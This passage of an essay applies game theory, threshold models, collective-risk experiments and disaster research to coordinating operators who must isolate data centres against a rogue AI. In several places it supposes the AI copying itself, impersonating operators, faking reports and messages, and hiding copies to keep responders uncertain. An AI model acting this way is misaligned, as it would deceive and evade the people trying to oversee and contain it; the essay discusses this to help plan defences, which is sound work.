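In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by staying online whatever the other does, so both stay online and get 0 when they could have had 2. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation*, notes that this incentive ruins cooperation when the players meet only once and answer to no higher authority. In the coordination game, each company does best by doing what the other does, so neither has a reason to cheat. Isolating is worthwhile only if a company thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to isolate too, because it gives up 4 for a chance to save 6.

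That level of confidence is difficult to reach in a large group. Suppose the same costs and benefits applied to 100 operators, all of whom had to isolate. If one operator thought each of the other 99 had an independent 99% chance of isolating, it would put the chance that they all would at about 37%. Because that is well below two-thirds, the operator would stay online. The others could work this out and become less confident too. It is therefore possible that nobody would isolate, even if every operator wanted to and was nearly sure of each of the others.

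Research on eradicating diseases describes two kinds of collective-action problem. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* explains that in some cases each country will act once it is convinced that all the others will. In other cases, the last country has no reason to eliminate the disease even after every other country has done so, and it needs to be paid or penalised. Writing about firms that fix prices, Olson noted that when everyone has to take part, any single holdout has "extraordinary bargaining power". The owner of the last connected data centre could be in the same position.

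Penalties can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose a company in the first game lost 2 for staying online after the other had isolated. It would get 1 instead of 3, less than the 2 it would get by isolating. Each company would still need confidence that the other would isolate, but neither would be tempted to cheat. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, had a similar effect. Once enough countries had signed, it imposed trade sanctions on those that did not comply. Anomaly credits these conditional sanctions with discouraging free-riders and assuring countries that others would act. Repeated dealings can have the same effect, since a company that cheats today may get no help next time.

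The coordination game can also turn into a prisoner's dilemma. If a company that stayed online could win customers worth 3 from a rival that had isolated itself, it would do better to stay online even if it was sure the rival would isolate. Companies facing a weakest-link task therefore may not all want to cooperate, and an emergency plan may need a rule against poaching customers during a shutdown.

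If members of a group lack only confidence that the others will act, good information may be enough. Varian shows that when members of a weakest-link group act in turn, and each can see what the previous one did, they reach the highest level of effort that the least willing member will match instead of getting stuck at a lower one. He adds that a legal standard of care can help by giving everyone the same level of effort to aim for. During an emergency, operators would therefore need a way to prove to one another that they had isolated their systems. A rogue AI that could imitate them could pose as other operators and falsely report that they were still online.

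### How one person can stop a mobilisation

People who act in turn do not all need the same encouragement. Some move first, and others wait for company. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled situations in which the costs and benefits of a choice depend on how many others have already made it. His example was a riot, which becomes less risky to join as it grows. Each person has a personal threshold, the number of others who have to join before that person does. (This is different from a group's threshold, the level of joint effort it needs to avoid a loss.)

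Suppose 100 people have personal thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts without waiting for anyone, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would act alone, because everybody else would be waiting for at least two others. An observer who saw only these outcomes might conclude that the two groups wanted very different things, even though they differ only slightly in one person's threshold.

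Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state that for everyone to join, the number of people whose thresholds have been met must exceed the number who have already joined at every point before the end. Even a group that is eager to act can fail to meet this condition. If all 100 people in a group have a threshold of 1, each needs only one other person to start, but no one will go first.

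For planners, this suggests recruiting more people who will act first. In the stalled example, replacing the person whose threshold changed with someone whose threshold is 0 is enough for all 100 to join again. If ten cloud companies promised to isolate their systems at an agreed escalation trigger, whatever anyone else did, the response would have some protection against several hesitant members. But those companies would start a shutdown just as effectively on a false alarm, which is a reason to choose the trigger carefully.

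Granovetter did not test his model against data, and its precise predictions assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko gave simulated people a small chance of joining too early, failing to join or dropping out. The groups' behaviour became more predictable, because an occasional early joiner could carry the group past a gap in thresholds. Groups that had seemed unable to start sometimes did so spontaneously, and the effects of chance were stronger in larger groups. Real mobilisations may therefore be sturdier than the 100-person example implies. But people respond to what they can see, and the process can stall if the first to act are strangers to those who would follow next. Cutting communications to contain an AI might stall the human response in this way.

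The possibility of sudden mobilisation also counts against forecasts in which society does nothing. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment by AI in which society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people may organise because of what they expect AI to do, well before it happens. The criticism is fair, but expectations can also keep people from acting. In a bank run, an example Jedlička mentions, customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Similarly, operators who believe that a joint shutdown will fail can make it fail by staying online.

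### When groups govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged Olson's conclusion, known as the "zero contribution thesis", with evidence of groups that did cooperate. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations without private ownership or central government control. The arrangements that lasted shared features that she called design principles. Members knew who belonged to the group and where the shared resource ended. The rules suited local conditions, and the people they applied to could help change them. Members, or monitors who answered to them, checked that everyone complied. Penalties began small and rose for repeat offenders, and there were cheap ways to settle disputes. Governments respected the group's right to organise, and larger systems consisted of smaller groups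 arranged in layers.

The comparison with AI is loose, because a cow that grazes on a shared pasture leaves less grass for the others, whereas one person's safety from a rogue AI doesn't reduce anyone else's. Ostrom's communities also had advantages that responders to a rogue AI would lack. Villagers know who belongs to their village, but nobody has a full list of the people who own enough chips to run a dangerous model, and the AI might pose as one of them. Farmers who share a canal meet every season, so someone who takes too much water this year can expect to be punished next year. After a single catastrophic emergency, there might be no later chance to punish a company that stayed online. The villagers had decades to learn which rules worked, while responders might have days or hours.

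These gaps are narrower among the few companies that develop the most capable models or rent out large numbers of chips. They know one another, expect to do business for years, and can learn from the incidents of 2026. They could agree on rules, inspections and penalties before an emergency. Such an agreement would not bind the owners of private clusters, and in a weakest-link problem one of those owners could undo it.

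## What do experiments show about groups that must act together to avoid a loss?

In experiments by economists and biologists, volunteers receive money and lose much of it unless their group contributes enough to a common cause. The researchers mostly had climate change in mind, but each player has to choose between giving something up and hoping that others will give enough, as a cloud company would in an AI emergency. Groups that can communicate usually succeed when they know exactly how much they have to contribute, and do much worse when they don't. This uncertainty would make it harder to coordinate a response to a rogue AI, because nobody would know how much was enough.

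### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced what became the standard version. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, then sees what the others gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players take home whatever they have left. If it holds less, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they have left, depending on the experimental condition. Nobody gets back what they put into the account. The €120 threshold is an average of €20 per player, or €2 a round.

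A selfish player has a reason to contribute only if the loss is likely enough. Let W be the player's money at the start, c the fair share and p the probability of the loss. Suppose that the player is pivotal, meaning that the others will give their shares and the group will reach the threshold only if this player does too. A player who contributes goes home with W − c. A player who gives nothing keeps W with probability 1 − p, which is worth (1 − p)W on average. So contributing pays if

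W − c > (1 − p)W, or more simply c < pW

With W = 40 and c = 20, p has to be greater than one half.

| Chance of loss | Payoff for a pivotal player who gives €20 | Average payoff for one who gives nothing | Groups that reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The results follow the condition, except that half of the groups failed when the risk of loss was 90%, even though a pivotal player had €16 to gain. Players don't know whether they are pivotal, and if the others give too little, a fair share is wasted. This makes it a coordination game in which everyone giving €20 and everyone giving nothing are both stable outcomes. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, point out that most of the groups that failed missed the threshold by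 a small margin. This is the worst outcome, because the players would have been better off giving nothing.

Players have more reason to contribute once they have given part of their share. A player who has already given s still owes c − s and has W − s left to lose, so giving the rest is worthwhile if c − s < p(W − s). In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues had a computer contribute €2 of each player's money in each of the first three rounds of a game with a 50% chance of loss. After those rounds, stopping was worth €17 on average and paying the rest of a fair share was worth €20. Five of ten groups reached the threshold, compared with one of ten in the 2008 experiment at the same odds. The comparison is rough, because the computer also made free-riding impossible in the opening rounds. Still, operators who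 had already completed most of a costly shutdown would have a better reason to finish it than they had to start it.

Players also have a reason to wait. Abou Chakra and Traulsen ran a computer simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the risk of loss was high, the winning strategy was to give nothing in the first half of the game and a full share in the second. Waiting carries no penalty in this game, since a late euro counts as much as an early one. When they added interest to the common account, most contributions moved to the first half. Disconnecting a data centre early would likewise do more against an AI that was still copying itself. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* also argues against waiting when the danger is uncertain.

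Results also depend on who plays. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues ran the 90% version at a fair in Barcelona with 324 members of the public, aged 11 to 73. Every group reached the threshold. The players gave more than their fair share from the start and gave less once they had secured the total, whereas the successful groups of 2008 had to catch up in the last rounds. It is unclear why the Barcelona groups did so much better, though people who volunteer for an experiment at a fair may be unusually public-spirited. Whatever the reason, the 2008 success rate of one half is a poor guide to how other people would behave.

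### Known and unknown thresholds

All of these players knew that €120 would be enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) examined what happens when players don't know how much is enough. They put 400 students into groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of a game. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every player, no matter who bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15.

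In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips. In the other versions, the loss was uncertain (anywhere from €10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (anywhere from 100 to 200 chips), or both were. A computerised spinning wheel picked the actual figures after the players had decided. Before deciding, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, but they didn't have to keep to either.

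When groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight of ten avoided it. In each of the two that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups avoided the loss when only its size was uncertain. When the threshold was uncertain, average purchases fell from about 150 chips to fewer than 80. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the loss. The other four had at least an 80% chance of it, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun.

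The students had a sensible reason to hold back. If all ten players bought all 20 of their chips, the group would be safe, and each player would finish €14 better off than if nobody had bought any. But when a group is on course for 200 chips, a player who buys one fewer saves €0.95, which is the chip's price less the €0.05 it pays back. Buying one fewer also raises the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which costs that player €0.15 on average. Each player therefore does better by holding back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold were known to be 150 and the group were on course for exactly 150, buying one chip fewer would cost that player the whole €15.

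Uncertainty about the damage does not have this effect. A player who bought no chips instead of a fair share of 15 would save €5.25, which is less than even the smallest possible loss of €10.

The reasoning gives a precise limit to how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Let X be each player's loss, k the net cost of one more unit of effort, and R the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. The last unit raises the chance of success by 1/R, so it is worth giving only if X/R is at least k, or

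R ≤ X/k

In this game X/k is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the prediction with five ranges, each centred on 150, and ten groups per range.

| Where the threshold could lie | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
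| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The drop came between widths of 10 and 20, as the formula predicted. At a width of 10, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance. At 20, no group escaped. The figures in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups, which leaves the three rows between them as the new evidence. Those rows are also the most persuasive, because it is hard to think of another explanation for such a sharp change in behaviour over ten chips.

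An uncertain threshold does less harm in a game with many rounds than in a game with one. Dannenberg and other colleagues ran the ten-round game with a threshold anywhere from €0 to €240, and groups had about a 42% chance of escaping the loss, compared with 100% when they knew the threshold. Players seem to keep contributing for longer when they can watch one another's contributions build up than when they have to decide once.

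### Does a warning help?

If uncertainty is the obstacle, better information might remove it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at an Australian university. Participants played the ten-round game in groups of six. Each started with 40 Australian dollars and stood to lose 90% of whatever they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew at first only that it was between $0 and $240. In round 6, without advance notice, the researchers told some of these groups that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

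| What the groups knew | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning did not help. The precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of escape also rose, from 42% to 61%, but the increase was not statistically significant, and with ten groups for each version it could be luck. The researchers think more groups would have confirmed the increase. They may be right, since the result fits the earlier experiments, but this is still a guess.

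Even after the precise warning, most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left them with an even chance of disaster. Another $2 from each player would have raised the total to $132 and eliminated the risk, but only two groups in ten reached that amount. If a government published a range for the effort needed to contain an AI, operators might also aim for the middle, so the government would do better to ask for the amount at the top.

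A warning can also come too late. Barrett and Dannenberg cautioned in 2014 that signs of an approaching tipping point may be missing or false, and tend to appear when little time is left to act. In the Australian experiment, by contrast, every group still had enough money in round 6 to reach safety. Responders might learn precisely how far an AI had spread but no longer have the means to stop it.

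### Talking and pledging

Simple messages can keep a group from giving up. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, had 351 students in southern China play the ten-round game with a 50% chance of loss. Between two of the rounds, some groups could answer up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected to succeed and whether others should do more, and see one another's answers. With these messages, success rose from a little over 50% to over 90% in groups of three, from over 30% to 60% in groups of seven, and from about 10% to about 20% in groups of eleven. Only eight groups of eleven played under each condition, so the last difference may reflect a single group. But the researchers repeated the experiment twice, once with volunteers from 33 nations, and got nearly the same results.

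Among the groups that failed, those without messages fell behind early and then stopped trying, while those with messages worked to catch up and narrowly missed the target. The messages influenced people who were already willing to contribute but needed some sign that others were too, and made no difference to habitual free-riders.

In the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, seven groups in ten succeeded when players could announce twice how much they planned to give, compared with five in ten when they could not. Players mostly kept their word. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where all groups could make pledges, almost everyone kept them when the threshold was known, but 82% of players broke them when it could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Players facing an uncertain threshold also proposed higher totals, about 166 chips against 150. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said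 they had used proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. Promises made by every cloud company at a meeting to isolate its systems would therefore be unreliable if each company privately doubted that its own part mattered.

### Unequal wealth

Tavoni and colleagues also ran a version with rich and poor players. For the first three rounds, the computer took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the poor players began making their own choices with €28 and the rich players with €40. Only two of ten groups reached the threshold. When players could announce their plans, six of ten did.

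Rich players gave more early on in groups that went on to succeed, with an average of €3.17 in their first free round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in the successful groups had evened out their total contributions. In the failed groups, poor players had given €18.17 each and rich players €12.83. Of the poor players, 90% agreed that the rich should give more, compared with 62% of the rich players.

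Inequality did less harm to groups of fairgoers in Barcelona, but they did not share the burden more fairly. Vicens and colleagues gave players in some groups unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60, and all of these groups succeeded. The poorest players contributed about 71% of their money and the richest about 47%. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor. Olson expected the opposite, that members with a lot at stake would carry the rest. The Barcelona players had received their money by chance a few minutes earlier, whereas Tavoni's poor players had watched the computer take theirs while the rich paid nothing. People may accept unequal burdens more readily when nobody seems to have avoided contributing.

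Some players can also face more danger than others. Vicens and colleagues describe an experiment by Burton-Chellew and others in which cooperation fell when the rich players were less at risk. In an AI emergency, the companies with the most computing power to switch off might also have the best security teams, while a small hospital with old equipment might be most at risk. If so, everyone else would watch closely to see whether the big companies disconnected early. Announcements about what those companies planned to do on day five would be a weak substitute.

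### Small groups inside large ones

Ostrom's work suggests dividing a large group into small ones that manage themselves. *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (Milinski and Marotzke, 2022) tested this with 396 students in groups of nine. Each group had to raise €180, or its members faced a 90% chance of losing the money they had left. Some groups played as a single unit, while others split into three teams of three. If a team raised its €60 share, each member earned an extra €8 whether or not the whole group succeeded, with a smaller bonus for teams that came close.

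The groups with paid teams raised significantly more than the undivided groups, and more than the €180 they needed. Their players chose to give nothing in about two rounds out of ten, compared with three in the undivided groups. The title presents this as support for Ostrom, but the groups differed in both teams and payments. Players may simply have given more because they got some of it back, which is Olson's selective incentive.

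In another version of the game, a team could vote to fine a rival team, but the fines had no measurable effect on how much the groups raised. Each fine cost €0.50 per member of the team imposing it and €2 per member of the team fined, and players used them about nine times a game. The researchers' explanation is that fining a whole team also punishes members who have paid their share, and those members then give less. If this carries over to real emergencies, cutting off a whole country or industry because of a few holdouts could lose the cooperation of everyone else in it. Penalizing only the operators that stayed online would avoid this problem.

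### Is a rogue AI the unfavourable case?

With a rogue AI, the threshold would be an amount of effort, such as the number of data centres that must disconnect to stop it spreading. Nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes uncontainable. That would depend on how much hardware it needed, how many copies existed and how quickly it could make more, and responders would be guessing at all three. The range of possible thresholds is very wide by the experiments' standards, and groups did badly with all but the narrowest ranges.

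To apply the formula to one company, suppose that 1,000 operators could each isolate their systems at a cost of $1 million, and that the number who must do so is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,000. One more operator isolating raises the chance of success by 1 in 500, so isolating pays only if that operator would lose more than $500 million in a failure. A company worth $200 million cannot lose that much, so on a strict calculation it stays online. If everyone knew that exactly 800 operators were needed, and 799 others were sure to act, the same company would isolate to avoid any loss above $1 million.

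The same formula also provides the best argument against pessimism, because a larger loss allows for more uncertainty and the loss from a rogue AI might be enormous. Managers who thought that their families could die would weigh more than the value of the company. This is a fair objection to treating the laboratory results as a forecast, but it applies only to people who believe in the danger. Many of them might expect an ordinary computer failure in the early days of an emergency, when isolation would do the most good.

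If isolation were a pure weakest-link problem, the threshold would be known, because every operator would have to act. But the games would still be misleading, because in them a generous player can cover for a selfish one, and many groups avoided the loss that way. No operator could cover for another in a weakest-link problem. The two groups that Barrett and Dannenberg saw fail with a known threshold, each because of one person, are probably a better guide to that situation.

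If the danger falls gradually as more operators disconnect, rather than at a sharp threshold, the outcome is harder to predict. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that the way risk declines with effort can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible. Nobody knows how the risk from a rogue AI would decline. Players in the experiments knew the odds, and they knew that effort at the top of the range would be enough. Responders would not know the odds, a condition economists call ambiguity, and could not name an amount of effort that was certain to work.

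An agreed escalation trigger would give everyone a definite number to act on, but it might lack the force of a known threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set the limit because one chosen by politicians would not be credible. A company that ignored an agreed trigger might face none of the automatic harm that comes from missing a real threshold, so the trigger would need penalties, like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. Barrett and Dannenberg also recommend technical standards that become more valuable as others adopt them, which is how the MARPOL treaty reduced oil spills from tankers. Network operators could likewise agree to reconnect only with companies that had passed the same checks, so that each new member gave the remaining companies another reason to join.

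### What the players did not face

The stakes in these experiments were small. Players in the Australian study took home about 20 dollars on average, half of it for turning up. Players in these experiments were also mostly students. Barrett and Dannenberg listed 20 related studies, and all but one used students. The success in Barcelona suggests that the public may cooperate better than students do. Results from either group tell us little about how an executive who has to answer to shareholders would act, or a hospital manager who could cost lives with either choice.

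In other ways, cooperation was harder in the laboratory than it would be in practice. Most players were anonymous strangers who would never meet again, and no authority could compel them. Neither is true of the companies that run the largest data centres. But the largest groups tested had only eleven members, and in the Chinese experiments success fell steeply as groups grew.

The experiments are also a limited guide to how quickly people could respond to a rogue AI. A laboratory round lasts until everyone has decided, but the players in Barcelona took only about eight seconds a round and still succeeded. People can evidently cooperate fast when the choice is a single number and the threshold is fixed. Disconnecting a factory takes longer than tapping a tablet, and an AI that was copying itself would raise the threshold while its operators were still deciding.

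None of the experiments had an adversary. A spinning wheel set the threshold, the screens showed everyone's true contributions, and every message came from a real player. A rogue AI might hide its copies to keep the range of possible thresholds wide. It might also try to make the threshold look out of reach, because players do best to stop contributing once it is. The anonymous yes-or-no answers that nearly doubled success in the Chinese experiments would be especially easy to fake, and a few false ones might persuade willing people that nobody else would act.

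## How do ordinary people behave when disaster strikes?

Since the early 1950s, sociologists have studied how people behave in real emergencies, often by going to the scene of a flood or an earthquake and interviewing the people there. They have found that mass panic is rare and that survivors and neighbours do much of the early work. These findings are encouraging for planning a response to a rogue AI, but most of the evidence comes from dangers that people could see for themselves. And after industrial accidents, when there is someone to blame, people in the affected communities have often turned on one another.

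### The evidence on panic

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli reported in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (1993) that nearly everyone in a disaster is afraid, but panic is extremely rare. By panic he meant fleeing wildly, running about aimlessly or breaking down in hysterics. He drew on more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center, which he co-founded in the United States, and on other researchers' work in some three dozen countries. People usually went towards the damage to help, or searched for relatives. Crime almost always fell. Officials with important jobs mostly stayed at work, even when worried about their families.

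People can die in a disaster without panicking, as happened in the 1977 fire that killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky. About 1,200 guests were in a room with three exits, and when staff told them to leave, most lined up calmly at the two side doors. Some screamed and pushed once smoke and flames came in, but few attacked or shoved aside the people in front of them. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, concludes that more guests would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

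Clarke acknowledges that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there are no statistics on how often people panic. He relies partly on a letter from Quarantelli, who could recall only "a very few marginal instances" from nearly 700 field studies. The claim that panic is rare also depends on how panic is defined. A passenger on a plane that crashed in Arkansas in 1999 said that "panic set in", but he also described helping to widen a hole in the fuselage and letting a flight attendant and several other people out before him. Clarke counts this as fear without panic. That seems right, but a researcher who defines panic narrowly enough will seldom find any.

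According to Quarantelli, people may flee in panic when they face a sudden, direct threat to their lives in a small space, think they can still get out, and see no prospect of help from those around them. A nightclub fire can meet these conditions, but an AI spreading through computer networks usually would not, unless it caused something like a fire.

A run on the banks is more likely. Before 1 January 2000, when many people expected computers to fail because of the way they stored dates, the chair of the US Federal Reserve worried that customers would rush to withdraw their money. The research on panic offers little reassurance about this, because someone who takes out cash when the bank's computers might fail tomorrow is behaving sensibly, even if the resulting run ruins the bank.

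### Neighbours and new groups

Survivors usually start searching for others before the worst is over, and Quarantelli reports that they typically carry out more than 90% of rescues. They take injured people to hospital in whatever vehicles they can find. Most people who need food or shelter turn to friends and relatives well before they approach a relief organisation.

Organisations also adapt to disasters. In 1968, Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, the center's other leading sociologist, sorted the groups that respond to disasters into four types, based on whether a group was doing its regular work and whether its structure existed before the disaster. *Organizational Adaptation to Crises* (Dynes and Aguirre, 1976) gives an example of each type. The last column of this table adds a hypothetical example for a rogue AI.

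| Type | Tasks | Structure | Example | With a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Regular | Old | City police direct traffic after a tornado | A cloud company's security team closes a hijacked account |
| Expanding | Regular | New | Red Cross volunteers run a shelter after a hurricane | A reserve of computer specialists reports for duty |
| Extending | New | Old | A construction company digs through debris | A university's computing staff help local clinics |
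| Emergent | New | New | A city engineer, a civil defence director and others coordinate the response to a flood | Engineers from rival companies meet to compare evidence |

An emergent group forms during a disaster to meet a need that nobody else is meeting. Dynes and Aguirre explain why established organisations leave such needs unmet. Police and fire departments mostly coordinate by plan, with set procedures and a clear hierarchy. In a disaster, conditions change too quickly for the plan, so people have to coordinate by feedback, which means passing on new information and adjusting to one another. Dynes and Aguirre regard the resulting surge of messages as necessary for coordination, though reviewers often treat it as a failure. Organisations that depend on a plan tend to refuse unfamiliar tasks, and newer or more flexible groups take them on.

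The more a response depends on quick messages between people who have just met, the more opportunities an AI has to join in by posing as a person. Requiring everyone to use official channels would reduce that risk, but would also slow down the groups that are best at dealing with surprises.

New groups do not always form in an emergency. *Group Emergence in Community Crises* (1969) compares three emergencies in which they formed with two in which they did not, and attributes the difference to social-psychological, cultural and structural conditions. In *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response*, Twigg and Mosel (2017) observe that such groups are common in urban disasters but seldom have a place in formal plans. Volunteers can get in the way when there is no plan for using them. Quarantelli describes regular staff leaving vital work to find tasks for a crowd of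 volunteers.

The 90% figure applies to pulling people out of rubble, which needs many hands and little training. Quarantelli points out that neighbours cannot perform surgery or restore power. They could not find a hidden copy of an AI either. But during a long shutdown they could carry messages, bring food and medicine to people who cannot leave home, and help a hospital whose computers are down. This would also help containment, because officials can keep a network disconnected for longer if people can manage without it.

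### Why strangers help one another

On 7 July 2005, bombers attacked three underground trains and a bus in London, killing 52 people. Most passengers were commuters who did not know one another. British officials had recently begun to recognise that the public had a role in emergencies, but they assumed that people's capacity to cope came from existing relationships. Drury (2025), in *20 years since the London bombings*, recalls that the attacks led him and his colleagues Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher to a different explanation, that people caught in the same danger start to think of themselves as one group. They then care about the other members, expect help from them, and find it easier to act together.

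The psychologists' 2009 study draws on accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses, including press reports and the team's own interviews. Survivors often helped one another and rarely behaved selfishly. While they waited more than 15 minutes for professional rescuers, they shared water, tied tourniquets and worked together to remove train doors, and they left in an orderly line. Interviewees said they felt united with the strangers around them.

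The study is better evidence that people helped than of why they did. People who behaved selfishly are less likely to volunteer an account of it, and newspapers tend to print stories of heroism. Survivors may also have felt the unity more strongly in retrospect. Later researchers have used surveys to test the explanation. *Collective resilience in the disaster recovery period* reports that a shared identity and seeing others help were associated with giving more help. This association fits Drury's account, but it would also appear if helping others made survivors feel part of a group.

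Clarke also thinks that a shared threat can bring strangers together, but he puts more weight on ordinary manners. People who queue and hold doors open on a normal day keep doing so in a fire. If ordinary manners are enough, people will help whatever the cause of the emergency, including a rogue AI. But if they need to feel that they share a fate, they may help less when the danger is hard to see or affects them unequally. Everyone in a bombed carriage can see the smoke, whereas an AI might shut down one hospital and empty one company's bank account while most people nearby notice nothing.

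According to the University of Sussex, where Drury works, his team advises the emergency services to treat the crowd as a resource and not to exclude people from protecting themselves. NATO has included the team's findings in its guidelines on psychological care after disasters.

### How long the help lasts

The Covid-19 pandemic is a closer comparison with a long network shutdown than a train bombing is. It lasted for years rather than minutes or hours, and people dealt with much of it from separate homes. In the spring of 2020, people in Britain set up more than 4,000 local mutual-aid groups, many within days of the first lockdown. Neighbours who had never met used messaging apps and leaflets to arrange shopping, collect prescriptions and phone isolated people.

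Participation fell within months, as restrictions eased and volunteers returned to work. Some groups survived by turning to other needs, such as food poverty. The drop was partly because less help was needed, so it does not prove that people would have given up during an emergency. But with a rogue AI, volunteers may find it hard to judge whether they are still needed. If officials kept networks offline to search for hidden copies of the AI after the visible damage had stopped, volunteers might conclude that the emergency was over. The mutual-aid groups also relied on working phones and messaging apps, and similar groups formed during a shutdown might have only the leaflets.

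### Officials who expect panic

*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) describes three ways that elites relate to panic: they may fear that the public will panic, they may cause panic, or they may panic themselves. Writers often call all three "elite panic". The paper's examples include the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. Clarke and Chess describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive", which is fair, because examples alone cannot show how often officials behave this way.

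The harm usually begins when officials withhold bad news to keep people calm. People notice that official statements conflict with other reports and stop trusting the officials, so when an important warning comes later, some ignore it and others do more than officials advise. Clarke's 2002 article describes US Army representatives who said that destroying old chemical weapons could not release any chemicals. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and the Army then assured people that there had been no danger. Clarke fears that residents might not believe the Army if there were a serious leak.

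The belief that the public panics in disasters is hard to change. *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003) describes its return after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though people had responded well. Most people in the World Trade Center below the floors that the planes hit had walked out alive. Clarke suggests that the belief lasts partly because it shifts blame to the victims. When 130 people died at a football match in Ghana in 2001, talk of a stampede drew attention away from the locked exits and from the police, who had fired tear gas into the crowd.

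The partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979 shows how people can respond when officials seem unreliable. According to Clarke, the company that ran the plant did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the accident was, because it was trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". Two days after the accident began, the state's governor advised the few thousand pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. A survey for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles had left.

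Most of them drove to stay with friends or relatives rather than fleeing in panic. Many said in the survey that the information they had received was confusing. Perhaps fewer would have left if the company had been open from the start. But honesty alone might not have kept most of them at home, because radiation is invisible and frightening, and advice that protects only children is likely to make other parents and neighbours wonder about their own safety.

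If a government asked the owners of one type of computer to disconnect during an AI emergency, many other people might disconnect too. This could slow the AI's spread but also cut off pharmacies and volunteers that officials were counting on. A warning should therefore explain who can safely stay online, and why.

Officials would also have a reason for secrecy that they lack in a nuclear accident, because a rogue AI could read their announcements. They could keep the details of the search secret while telling people what the danger was, what to do and how certain the advice was. But an official who fears panic could easily withhold too much and say that the AI might be listening. That is a reason to let someone outside the response, such as a legislative committee, see what officials are withholding.

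### When there is someone to blame

*Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008) applies the findings about helpful behaviour to both natural and technological disasters. Other sociologists doubt that the two are so similar. They distinguish "altruistic" communities, which unite, from "corrosive" ones, which divide. Clarke (2003) re-examines this distinction in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*. William Freudenburg, who helped develop the idea of a corrosive community, argued that people worry about technology when the institutions responsible for it have not earned their trust.

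The best-known example is the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Steven Picou and his colleagues studied Cordova, a fishing town that lost much of its income. Some residents earned high wages from Exxon for cleaning up the oil, while others refused to work for the company that had spilled it. People disagreed about how much of the damage would last and who deserved compensation. Picou's team found high levels of stress years later and identified lawsuits over the spill as a major cause. The courts did not settle the main claim for damages until 2008, and by then some of the fishermen had died.

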